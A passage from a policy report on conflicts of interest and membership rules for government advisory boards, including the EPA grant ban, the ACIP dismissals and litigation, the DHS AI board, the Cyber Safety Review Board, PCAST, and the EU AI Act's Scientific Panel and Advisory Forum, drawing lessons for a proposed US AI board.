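The sponsor-only results are the most relevant to a board with developer employees, since they normally work for one company. But the voters in these studies were mostly doctors and scientists with outside income, not company staff. An employee whose salary and shares depend on a developer has a larger stake than a consultant who receives a few thousand dollars. The effect on votes might be larger too, though no FDA data measure it.

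The finding about several ties is only partly reassuring for AI. If a professor receives grants from three developers and the board is assessing one company's model, her interests in the other two may offset her interest in the first. But when the board is choosing the threshold for Warner's bill, all three developers might prefer a higher one, in which case her ties would reinforce each other.

Lurie found that no majority would have changed, but that result depends on members with ties being a minority. They made up a little over a quarter of voting participants in his study, whereas developer employees would hold half the seats under Roster A. The finding is therefore some reassurance about Roster B but very little about Roster A.

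Payments after board service are also a greater concern in AI because there are fewer companies. A doctor who displeases one drug maker can find work with many others, but a specialist in the most advanced AI models has only a handful of potential employers. A look-back period would not address this. Barring members from accepting money from developers for a year or two after they leave the board would, but it could also discourage the people the board most needs from joining.

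A government could easily copy the cap on waivers, but it would work differently on a single small board. The FDA could spread its waivers over dozens of committees and give more to the fields that needed them. On a board of 14, a 15% cap would allow only two members with waivers at any meeting, and the government would have to decide which two companies' employees to admit.

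## Environmental and vaccine committees: conflict rules as grounds for replacing experts

The FDA's conflict rules mostly keep individual members out of particular meetings, but other officials have cited conflicts of interest as a reason to replace whole groups of advisers. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed every member of the government's main vaccine committee. The EPA and Kennedy could each point to a real problem, but courts ruled against them, largely because they had not justified abandoning established practice.

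### The EPA's ban on grant holders

On October 31, 2017, EPA administrator Scott Pruitt barred anyone receiving an EPA grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees. He said that advisers should be independent of the agency, and that members of three scientific committees had received about $77 million in such grants over the previous three years.

A government grant creates dependence. Suppose a university toxicologist pays four laboratory staff from an EPA grant due for renewal next year. She may hesitate to criticise the agency in public and be too ready to believe that her subject needs more research. A ban on industry money, like the tobacco committee's, would not cover such grants.

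But the grant gives her little stake in most of the advice. If a committee recommends a stricter limit on soot, a power company may have to spend millions on filters, while the toxicologist's grant stays the same whichever limit the EPA picks. Her interest is stronger when the committee reviews her own EPA-funded research, but she could recuse herself from that discussion. Before 2017, the EPA had never found that a grant gave an adviser a financial conflict of interest, according to ArentFox Schiff's *First Circuit Decision Signals Vulnerability of EPA Directive*.

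Pruitt's order also treated similar kinds of dependence differently. State, tribal and local agencies could keep both their EPA grants and their seats, although a state environment department may rely on federal money more than a university does. A chemical company employee could still serve under the ordinary ethics rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued, arguing that the order unlawfully favoured scientists with industry ties.

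GAO reported in 2019 that the share of academics on the EPA's Science Advisory Board had fallen by about 27 percentage points in a little over a year, and on its Board of Scientific Counselors by about 45 points. The grant ban was only one cause, since Pruitt had already declined to renew many members' terms.

### The 2020 rulings

In February 2020, Denise Cote, a federal trial judge in Manhattan, held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* that the EPA had not given an adequate reason for abandoning its earlier practice. She vacated the ban in April, and the agency did not appeal. Also in April, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the EPA in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. The court found that the agency had long accepted that grant holders could give it impartial advice and had not explained why it changed its position.

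Both decisions rested on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to overturn an agency's action if it is arbitrary or poorly explained. Neither ruled out that a grant could be a conflict of interest. The EPA might have been able to defend a similar ban if it had shown that grant holders gave slanted advice and that recusal could not solve the problem.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' case was instead about whether a court can enforce FACA's requirement that a board be fairly balanced. ArentFox Schiff explains that a trial judge in Massachusetts dismissed the case on the grounds that the law does not define "fairly balanced" or give judges a meaningful standard to apply. In March 2020 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, disagreed and revived the case. The later challenge to Kennedy's vaccine committee was based on that decision.

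### Changing the EPA's boards without a rule

In March 2021 Michael Regan, President Biden's EPA administrator, dismissed everyone on the Science Advisory Board and the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee without using a ban on grant holders. Two scientists sued. Judge Timothy Kelly's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) summarises their claim that the agency had purged the committees to pursue climate policies that earlier members had thwarted. They argued, as Pruitt's critics had, that the new committees were not fairly balanced. Kelly ruled for the EPA.

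In January 2025, about a week after the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its own advisers, the EPA's acting administrator dismissed everyone on the same two science boards. Administrations of both parties had now done this within four years, and neither had to show that any member had a conflict of interest.

Pruitt's written rule was easier to challenge than these dismissals, because an official who can remove members at will usually needs no reason. The rule applied to a whole class of people and reversed a documented policy, so judges could ask for the reasons for it.

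### Kennedy's case against the vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), founded in 1964, advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its advice has unusual legal force because insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends without charging patients. Since 1993, it has also determined which vaccines a federal programme provides free to eligible children.

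On June 9, 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. In a *Wall Street Journal* article that day, he wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a "rubber stamp" for vaccines. He cited two older investigations.

The first was a House committee's 2000 inquiry into ACIP's 1998 vote on a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999 after doctors linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction. The committee found that four of the eight members who voted had ties to companies developing other rotavirus vaccines. As in the FDA studies, it is not obvious how ties to competitors would affect a vote, but these members had a financial connection to the market they were advising on.

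The second was a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general. It found that the CDC had accepted incomplete disclosure forms from 97% of the outside advisers reviewed, and had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts for 64%. These findings show that the agency's screening was poor, but they cover advisers across the CDC's committees, so they do not show how many ACIP members had a serious conflict.

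More recent data suggest that the problem had largely been solved. Genevieve Kanter, who also studied the FDA's drug committees, and colleagues examined ACIP members' disclosures in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025. The share of members reporting a conflict fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Personal income from vaccine makers, such as consulting fees, had become rare, and most of the remaining conflicts involved research funding. The researchers could count only what members disclosed. Kennedy removed all 17 members of the committee, though at a 5% rate only about one of them would have reported a conflict.

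The health department also justified the dismissals by saying that without them, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. An elected government may reasonably want advisers who will question its predecessors' policies, but this argument is about the members' views and who chose them. It applies equally to members with no financial ties to vaccine makers.

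### The replacements

Kennedy named eight new members two days later. One withdrew before the first meeting, during the required review of members' finances, so the conflict rules still had some effect.

Two of the others, Robert Malone and Martin Kulldorff, had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Under Judge Leon's reasoning about the tobacco committee, such work could create a conflict if the witness expected more of it and the committee was considering the same vaccine. The work would not justify excluding either man from every vaccine discussion.

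Kennedy also removed outside medical societies from the working groups that review evidence for the committee, on the grounds that they were "special interest groups". Many of the societies' members are paid to give vaccines, so they have a stake in vaccine policy. But the societies' representatives had no votes on the committee, and they supplied much of the practical knowledge of how doctors use vaccines.

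### How a court tested the new committee for balance

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over Kennedy's changes to COVID vaccine advice, and in November they added a challenge to the new committee. Judge Brian Murphy of the federal trial court in Massachusetts ruled on their request for temporary relief on March 16, 2026, and concluded that the committee probably violated FACA (Murphy, 2026, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

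Murphy followed the First Circuit's 2020 decision, which accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many ways but held that a court may review whether the balance it chose is fair, given the committee's work. He began with ACIP's function, which is to recommend how Americans should use vaccines. He then compared its members with the expertise its charter required, such as vaccine research or experience using vaccines in clinical practice.

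Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members in March 2026 had meaningful experience with vaccines. Kennedy had appointed two of those six in February, after the plaintiffs filed their motion, and Murphy simply assumed they were qualified. He found no evidence of relevant expertise for six others, including an emergency physician with more than 40 years of clinical experience. He found that the remaining three had some relevant background but not enough, including a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines, both in 2025.

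The government argued that the members all had advanced degrees and came from varied clinical and research backgrounds. Murphy accepted that many were experts in their fields. But the government had relied on the short biographies on the committee's website and had not explained how each person's experience related to vaccines. He acknowledged that fuller evidence might change his view of some of them.

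He also considered how Kennedy had chosen them. Appointments had historically taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, ethics forms and review by a steering committee. Murphy estimated that Kennedy's first round had taken less than four months, even on the most generous view. The department had not published a notice asking for nominations or explained why it had dropped its usual procedure.

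Murphy asked whether the members knew about vaccines, and reasoned that people without that expertise could not represent the range of opinion among experts. He therefore did not have to decide how many vaccine sceptics a balanced committee needs, and so avoided the main difficulty with the fair-balance claim in the tobacco case.

The approach may be harder to repeat. Murphy relied heavily on ACIP's charter and its membership balance plan, which described the mix of members the committee needed and how the agency would find them. Federal rules no longer require such plans. Without one, a court has fewer written commitments to hold an agency to, and the agency can usually rewrite a committee's charter. In June 2026 the department adopted a new charter that narrowed ACIP's role in recommending vaccines, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved*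 (2026). The outlet belongs to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the plaintiffs.

### A remedy that stopped the committee

The plaintiffs asked Murphy to stop the committee from meeting. The government argued that if he found a problem, he should suspend only enough appointments to restore balance. Murphy thought the government's approach would make him choose the members himself, while a ban on meetings would assume the department could not assemble a lawful committee. He instead suspended the appointments of all 13 members the plaintiffs had challenged.

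He also suspended their votes, including one to stop recommending routine COVID vaccination and an 8–3 vote to leave hepatitis B vaccination of most newborns to individual decisions. He suspended a January 2026 memo in which the CDC had cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP. He did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed.

With only two members left, ACIP could not function. Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the government, in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, that a single judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* that the committee had cancelled two meetings by early October. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference that nobody was updating advice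 on seasonal respiratory vaccines or considering an extra early vaccine dose in response to a measles outbreak.

The government blamed the order, saying the court might block any new members too. That was a reasonable worry, but Murphy had left the department free to appoint other people. It could have answered most of his objections by advertising the seats and choosing candidates who had worked on vaccines. The department has since invited nominations, due by December 31, 2026.

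The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments, leaving the rulings on the votes and the childhood schedule in place. At a hearing on October 6, the First Circuit's chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law authorised him to block the appointees. Barron found it hard to tell what injury the order was meant to prevent, according to Raymond. The judges could therefore agree that the committee was unbalanced and still find that Murphy should not have suspended the appointments.

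The government's other arguments could have wider consequences. It says the plaintiffs lack standing, which is why the cigarette companies lost the tobacco case. Murphy had held that people with a direct interest in a committee's purpose are injured when its membership is unfairly balanced. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs Response Brief* (2026) defends that view. The government also contends that appointing a member is not a final agency action, which the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires before a court can step in (*Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay*, 2026). If the First Circuit agrees, plaintiffs might be unable to challenge a board's membership until an agency acts on the board's advice.

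### Where fair balance can be enforced

Courts differ on the law of fair balance. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), three appeals judges gave three different answers, and one argued that nothing in FACA leaves the question entirely to the agency. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered the same question in its 2008 case about trade committees.

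| Court | Can judges decide whether a board is fairly balanced? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals court in Washington, 1989 | No majority view | The challengers lost |
| Ninth Circuit, 2008 | No | The challengers lost |
| First Circuit, 2020 | Yes, in light of the board's work | The challenge to the EPA's grant ban could proceed |
| Trial court in Washington, 2020 | Yes | The judge halted a commission on policing until it complied with FACA |
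| Trial court in Massachusetts, 2026 | Yes, using the board's work, its charter and how officials chose its members | The judge suspended 13 appointments and the committee's votes |

The same committee could therefore be open to challenge in Boston but not in San Francisco. Where judges do enforce the rule, they can suspend members, halt a board's work or stop an agency from using its advice, but none of the courts in the table chose a board's members. Losing in court may matter little to an agency that would rather have no advice than advice from its critics.

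Officials can also bypass a board. In August 2026 President Trump signed an executive order recommending fewer vaccines for most children, which Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* described as a response to a legal setback. Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that Kennedy was seeking members the same month for a different body, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, which had last met in 2024.

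### Protections that would have made a difference

Both officials chose remedies much broader than the problems they described. Pruitt could have required grant holders to recuse themselves when a committee discussed their own research or the programme that funded it. Kennedy could have removed members with serious conflicts, published everyone's disclosures in full and tightened the rules on research funding. Those steps would have dealt with the conflicts without giving either man a new majority.

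ACIP's members had fixed terms, but Kennedy could still remove them at will. A law allowing removal only for cause, as the Cruz–Warnock bill proposes for its commission, would have required him to justify removing each of the 17 members. New members would then have joined gradually as terms ended. But the same law would also protect Kennedy's appointees from the next health secretary.

A statute setting qualifications for ACIP's seats would have restricted whom Kennedy could appoint. ACIP's expertise requirements are instead in a charter that the Secretary signs. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA's clean air committee to include a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and someone representing state air pollution agencies. The EPA could still dismiss the committee's members in 2021 and 2025, but the requirement limits who can replace them. If Congress had required most ACIP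 members to have worked on vaccines, Murphy would have had a simpler question to answer.

The EPA administrator must choose the seven permanent members of the agency's scientific panel on pesticides from 12 nominees, six put forward by the National Institutes of Health and six by the National Science Foundation. Kennedy could hardly have replaced a committee in two days if outside bodies had to nominate its members. But he oversees the National Institutes of Health, so nominations to ACIP would need to come from a body he does not control. The National Academy of Sciences, which supplies candidates for the Chronic Hazard Advisory Panel, would be harder for him to influence.

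Warner's AI board would have few of these protections. Many academics who study AI depend on federal grants, so a Commerce Secretary could decide they were not truly independent and pass over them. Employees of AI developers would still be eligible, as company scientists were at the EPA. The bill also does not require outside nominations.

The board's power to approve replacements would offer some protection. But if the Secretary emptied the board by restricting every member's access to classified information, nobody would be left to approve replacements, and the bill does not provide for that situation.

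## Company executives as advisers: boards filled without a composition law

Judge Murphy could compare Kennedy's vaccine committee with a charter that described the expertise it needed. Many boards have nothing so specific, so the official who sets one up can appoint almost anyone. On two recent US boards of this kind, one at the Department of Homeland Security and one at the White House, most members were company executives. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated cyberattacks, included both company security experts and government officials, and had to decide what the company experts should do when it investigated their employers' competitors.

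### The Homeland Security board on AI

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board that would include AI experts from the private sector, academia and government "as appropriate". The order set no numbers and did not mention ties to developers. It relied on a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the Secretary exempt a board from FACA, and so from its fair-balance requirement, if the department publishes the board's purpose and membership. The Department of Homeland Security published this notice in April 2024 as *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024).

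Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members that month. The table sorts the names listed in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024), which reproduces the department's announcement.

| Kind of member | Seats | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of companies that build AI models | 8 | Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
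| Chief executives of other technology suppliers | 2 | AMD, Cisco |
| Chief executives of transport, energy and defence companies | 3 | Delta Air Lines, Occidental Petroleum, Northrop Grumman |
| Government officials | 3 | The White House, the state of Maryland, the city of Seattle |
| Heads of civil-rights and civil-liberties groups | 3 | Center for Democracy and Technology, Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights |
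| Scholars | 2 | Stanford University, Brookings Institution |
| Head of an AI testing organisation | 1 | Humane Intelligence |

Companies held 13 of the 22 seats, and developers alone held more than a third. Nvidia counts as a developer because it releases models, although it earns most of its money from chips. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, which organises public tests of AI models, was the only member who specialised in evaluation.

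Fei-Fei Li of Stanford was the only member based at a university, and in September 2024 she launched World Labs, a company that builds AI models. Biden's order did not require the department to add another academic.

Critics objected that companies selling AI would be advising the government on AI safety. The news site DailyAI also suggested that the omissions from the board might show the government's view of open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Meta, then the best-known US developer of such models, had no seat.

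Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which would explain Meta's absence. The board had some experience of open models, since Google had released open models in February 2024 and IBM had founded an alliance with Meta to promote them. But no member came from an organisation that worked mainly on open models, so nobody on the board had much to lose from advice that made such models harder to release.

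Mayorkas also defended the choice of so many executives, saying they understood that the board was not there to help them win business. A better defence is that their experience was relevant to the board's task. According to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*, the board was to advise on how AI is deployed in 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, such as energy, transport and financial services. Executives can draw on what they know about software failures at an airline during a busy weekend, for example, or about what their own AI products can't do.

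The companies also had different interests in who should pay for safety tests. If a power company buys an AI tool to help run its grid, the power company and the developer would each prefer the other to pay. The chief executives of Delta and Occidental, as potential customers, had reason to resist advice that left all the testing to buyers. But the developers and their suppliers shared an interest in wider use of AI, and none of them would earn more if the board told operators to keep it out of their control rooms.

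In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud companies, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Its recommendations for developers included testing their models for dangerous capabilities and supporting independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure. A board with eight developer chief executives was therefore willing to recommend duties for developers, but those duties were voluntary, so the companies gave up little by agreeing to them.

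### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Biden had created the Cyber Safety Review Board in a May 2021 order on cybersecurity. The order gave seats to five federal bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, and to private cybersecurity or software suppliers chosen by the Secretary. The private members included Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike. No Microsoft executive was on the board, according to CRN's *Microsoft Exchange Online Breach Receives U.S. Review Board Scrutiny*.

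In August 2023 the board began investigating an intrusion at Microsoft. Hackers linked to the Chinese government had obtained a digital key that Microsoft used to sign login credentials. They used it to forge credentials and read the email of senior US officials, including the Commerce Secretary.

Adkins had the expertise the investigation needed, because Google runs a competing email service and has to defend it against similar attackers. But Google could win customers if the board was harsh on Microsoft. As a member, she could also have seen confidential details of how Microsoft protected its systems. A confidentiality agreement would have stopped her from passing on documents, but she would still have returned to her job knowing which of Microsoft's defences were weak.

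She recused herself. The board's chair, Robert Silvers, told Lawfare, a publication on national security law, that "a handful" of other members did too. Alperovitch replaced her as deputy chair for the review, and 12 members participated fully.

His own position shows how hard it can be to decide who counts as a competitor. CrowdStrike sells security software that competes with Microsoft's, but he had left the company in 2020. Under Section 208, that past job alone would not be a conflict.

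In its April 2024 report, the board found that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors (quoted in Schneier, 2024, *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*). Joyce (2024), a board member, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that Microsoft's decisions to give security a lower priority were a root cause. The board also compared Microsoft unfavourably with other cloud companies, which used protections that Microsoft lacked.

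That comparison was valuable to Microsoft's competitors. In May 2024, Google cited the report while promoting its own office software as a safer alternative. If a Google executive had helped write it, Microsoft could have attacked the findings as a rival's work. Instead, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee in June that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised.

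Despite the recusals, the board could still learn from Microsoft's competitors by interviewing people who took no part in its deliberations. It gathered evidence from 20 organisations and experts, including technology companies. A rival could therefore explain how it protected its own signing keys without seeing Microsoft's confidential answers or helping to decide how much blame Microsoft deserved.

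Recusal would be harder to manage on a small AI board. If a board with Roster A's membership investigated an accident at one developer, that company's employee would have to withdraw, and so would the employees of its competitors. All seven developer employees might have to withdraw, leaving the other seven members to finish the work. If those seven developer employees held most of the board's technical knowledge, the board would lose that knowledge when it needed it to explain the accident.

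### Proposals for full-time members

The Senate Homeland Security Committee held a hearing on the review board in January 2024, before the Microsoft report came out. Witnesses questioned whether people with demanding jobs at agencies and companies had enough time or independence to investigate major incidents. They discussed giving the board full-time members and staff, as the National Transportation Safety Board has for investigating plane crashes.

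The transportation board also separates gathering facts from judging them. After a crash, it usually invites the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to help collect evidence. Their engineers can identify a broken part or explain a warning light, but they do not take part in the board's analysis or decide the probable cause.

Full-time members could not also work for a competitor. But they would need salaries, and after a few years they would know less about current systems than people who still defended them every day. The board would therefore rely more on its staff and witnesses for that knowledge.

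They might also be freer to examine the government. Biden had ordered the review board to start with the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers entered several federal agencies. It began instead with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. The department explained, correctly, that others had already studied SolarWinds closely. But officials from some of the affected agencies sat on the board and would have had to investigate what their own colleagues had missed, a problem that removing company employees would not have solved.

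In 2023, the department had asked Congress to make the board permanent and let it issue subpoenas, which are orders to hand over evidence. Subpoenas would have worsened the competitor problem, because a company could no longer have withheld its secrets from a board that included its rivals. Congress did not pass the proposal before the board lost its members.

### The January 2025 dismissals

On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting Homeland Security Secretary Benjamine Huffman ended all current memberships on the department's advisory committees. In his memo, he cited a commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources and putting national security first, and did not accuse any member of a conflict of interest.

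The dismissals emptied both the AI board and the Cyber Safety Review Board. The review board had not finished investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications companies. Trump also revoked Biden's order on AI the same day, ending the requirement to have an AI board.

Neither the careful recusals in the Microsoft case nor the wide range of groups on the AI board protected the two boards' members. Executive orders and the Secretary's decisions created both boards, so a new administration could undo them without Congress. A statute would have made the boards harder to abolish, but the pipeline committees show that a statute does not necessarily stop a Secretary from dismissing members.

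Two of the dismissed AI board members, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, were on another government board 14 months later.

### The President's Council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology gives the White House advice from outside the federal government. Trump re-created it in an order of January 23, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025). The order allows up to 24 members and requires those from outside government to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". It reserves no seats for any group and has no conflict-of-interest clause.

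Trump named the council's first 13 outside members in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists them with two co-chairs, the venture capitalist David Sacks and the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. The council still had room for nine more members.

Presidents have long put business people on the council, but usually in smaller numbers. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists, and only two were chief executives. The other five were heads of research or chief technology officers, according to Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*. The only university scientist in the new group was John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

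R&D World (2026) concluded that all 13 had a financial stake in AI. The table groups them by their main connection to the industry.

| Connection to AI | Members | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that build leading models | Sergey Brin (Alphabet), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Alphabet's quarterly cloud revenue grew 48% on AI demand |
| Chips, servers and cloud computing | Huang (Nvidia), Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle) | Oracle has a five-year partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion |
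| Investment firms | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm) | Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
| Energy companies | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) | Oklo has a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear power deal with Meta |
| Other technology | David Friedberg (The Production Board), Martinis (Qolab) | Martinis co-founded Qolab, a quantum computing company |

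Brin and Zuckerberg could gain or lose directly from rules on AI models, while DeWitte would be affected mainly through demand for electricity. Martinis has the least clear stake, because his company works on a different technology.

The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, argued in *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) that the council lets executives lobby the President without hiring lobbyists. It also said the members lacked technical expertise, which is unfair to several of them. Su has a doctorate in electrical engineering, and Brin helped invent Google's search engine.

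The lobbying complaint is stronger, but some members hardly needed a seat on the council to be heard. According to the same article, Huang told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials were available every time he called. The council gives such members a formal role in writing advice to the government, which a private phone call does not.

Trump's order doesn't make clear which ethics rules the outside members must follow. It calls them "distinguished individuals and representatives", which could describe special government employees, representative members or a mixture. Section 208 would apply only to the special government employees, and its exemption for small shareholdings would not cover most of them. R&D World put Huang's wealth, which is mostly Nvidia stock, at $137 billion. As a special government employee, he would need a waiver to help write rules for the chip industry.

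Ethics waivers allowed Sacks to keep many technology investments while serving part-time as the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He sold some holdings, including stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, Michigan Public (2025) reported. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and said they lacked rigorous analysis.

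Sacks's sale of his stakes in large AI companies removed some obvious conflicts. But a company in which he had a small stake could still have benefited greatly from a policy he worked on, so a waiver covering hundreds of investments needed careful reasoning about which ones mattered. His term as special adviser ended in March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit for special government employees, according to The Daily Signal. He stayed on as co-chair of the council.

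Executives can also depend on the government they advise, much as Scott Pruitt thought scientists with EPA grants depended on the EPA. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its most advanced chips in China. In November 2026 its board reinstated Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after he resigned. *Congress Presses Ahead with Nvidia National Security Investigations* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that President Trump intervened personally to secure his return and that congressional committees were investigating the company. An adviser in that position may hesitate to tell the President that his AI policy is wrong, even when the criticism would not reduce the company's sales.

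### Advice on using AI and advice on regulating one's employer

The council's work moved closer to its members' own businesses in October 2026, when a White House AI task force commissioned a report from it on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force had 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle rapid AI development, according to Gold (2026) in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It also told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

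If the council considered recommending that developers report every escape from a test environment within three days, Brin and Zuckerberg would be advising the President on their own companies' legal duties, because the rule would apply to Google and Meta. Nvidia would be affected less directly, since its sales would suffer only if the rule slowed AI development enough to reduce demand for chips. The tobacco case involved a similar dispute, over whether a menthol ban would benefit people who consulted for makers of stop-smoking products.

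If the council instead advised hospitals on how to introduce AI tools, the same executives would have less at stake and could explain which mistakes the tools tend to make, what records a hospital should keep and how often it should repeat its tests. They might still be too optimistic about their products, but the hospitals could check the advice against their own experience and decline to buy.

Advice on using AI is not always clearly separate from advice on regulating it. Advice that every hospital should test its AI tools could also be a way of arguing that developers need not test them. The same issue arose when the Homeland Security board's framework divided responsibilities between developers and their customers. Officials choosing advisers should therefore consider who would bear the cost of each likely recommendation, as well as whether the board's official subject is the use of AI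 or its regulation.

The President could reduce the problem on the council by filling the remaining seats with independent experts and evaluation specialists. Trump's order also lets the council create technical advisory groups in consultation with its co-chairs, and one of these could prepare the material on accountability. The executives could then supply facts and recuse themselves from recommendations that would bind their own companies. But little time remains, because the order ends the council on January 23, 2027, unless the President extends it, and the task force's 120 days end around mid-February.

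## The European Union's answer: one panel for independent experts, another for stakeholders

If the President's Council recommends new duties for AI developers, some of its members will be advising on rules for their own companies. The European Union has tried to avoid that problem by creating two bodies under the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts sit on a Scientific Panel, and companies sit on an Advisory Forum with academics and civil-society groups. Warner's bill would instead give independent experts and developer employees equal votes on one board.

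The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, appointed both panels in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They advise the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

| | Scientific Panel (Article 68) | Advisory Forum (Article 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 174, plus five permanent members |
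| Developer employees | Barred | Eligible |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable once |
| Main subject | General-purpose models and their risks | The whole Act, including technical standards |
| Formal powers | Can issue alerts and ask the AI Office to demand information from developers | Advises when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks |
| Leadership | A chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints after the panel recommends them | Two co-chairs, whom the members elect |

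### How the Commission chose 60 experts

Article 68, which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, requires panel members to have expertise in AI and to be independent of any "provider", the Act's word for a developer. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules and caps the panel at 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity and cannot send a substitute.

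It also sets national quotas. Each of the 27 EU countries should have one to three nationals on the panel, and so should Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the EU's single market. The Commission can depart from these limits if a country has no qualified applicants or the panel would otherwise lack important expertise. At least four-fifths of the members must come from these 30 countries. If two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one whose gender has fewer members on the panel.

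The European Commission's list of members includes at least one person from every EU country. Of the 60 members, 49 come from the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two Americans and a Chinese national. Warner's board could hardly have such a mix of nationalities, because its members would need Top Secret clearances.

The quotas can exclude good candidates. If the four best specialists in computer security were all French, the Commission could normally appoint only three of them. The quotas are based on nationality, and nothing in the regulation limits how many members can come from one institution, even though colleagues may be more likely to share a view of AI's risks. Three academics on the panel, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, are from a single research centre at the University of Cambridge, but they count toward the Irish, Italian and Spanish quotas.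 Two other panel members are former members of the centre.

The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) listed eight fields of expertise and required each candidate to show experience in at least one. The first was evaluating what general-purpose models can do and how they behave. Others included cyberattacks, developers' own security and measuring computing power. Like Warner's bill, the call named evaluation as a useful skill but did not reserve a fixed number of seats for it.

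Members have more protection from dismissal than most US advisers. The regulation lets the Commission remove people who lose their independence or break confidentiality, and the call also lets it remove those who can no longer contribute effectively. US Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. needed no such grounds to dismiss 17 vaccine advisers. But the two-year terms of all 60 EU experts end in mid-2028, so the Commission could still replace the whole panel then by not renewing them.

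The Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, and only if it has named them as rapporteur (the lead on a task) or contributor. Other members receive travel expenses. A professor who spent three weeks investigating a model on her own initiative would earn nothing for it. This gives the AI Office some influence over which work members can afford to do, although Article 68 forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

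### Alerts and requests for information

Independence from developers matters more on this panel than on many advisory boards, because its members can start a process that ends in enforcement. If at least 31 of its 60 members agree, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model that may pose a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU.

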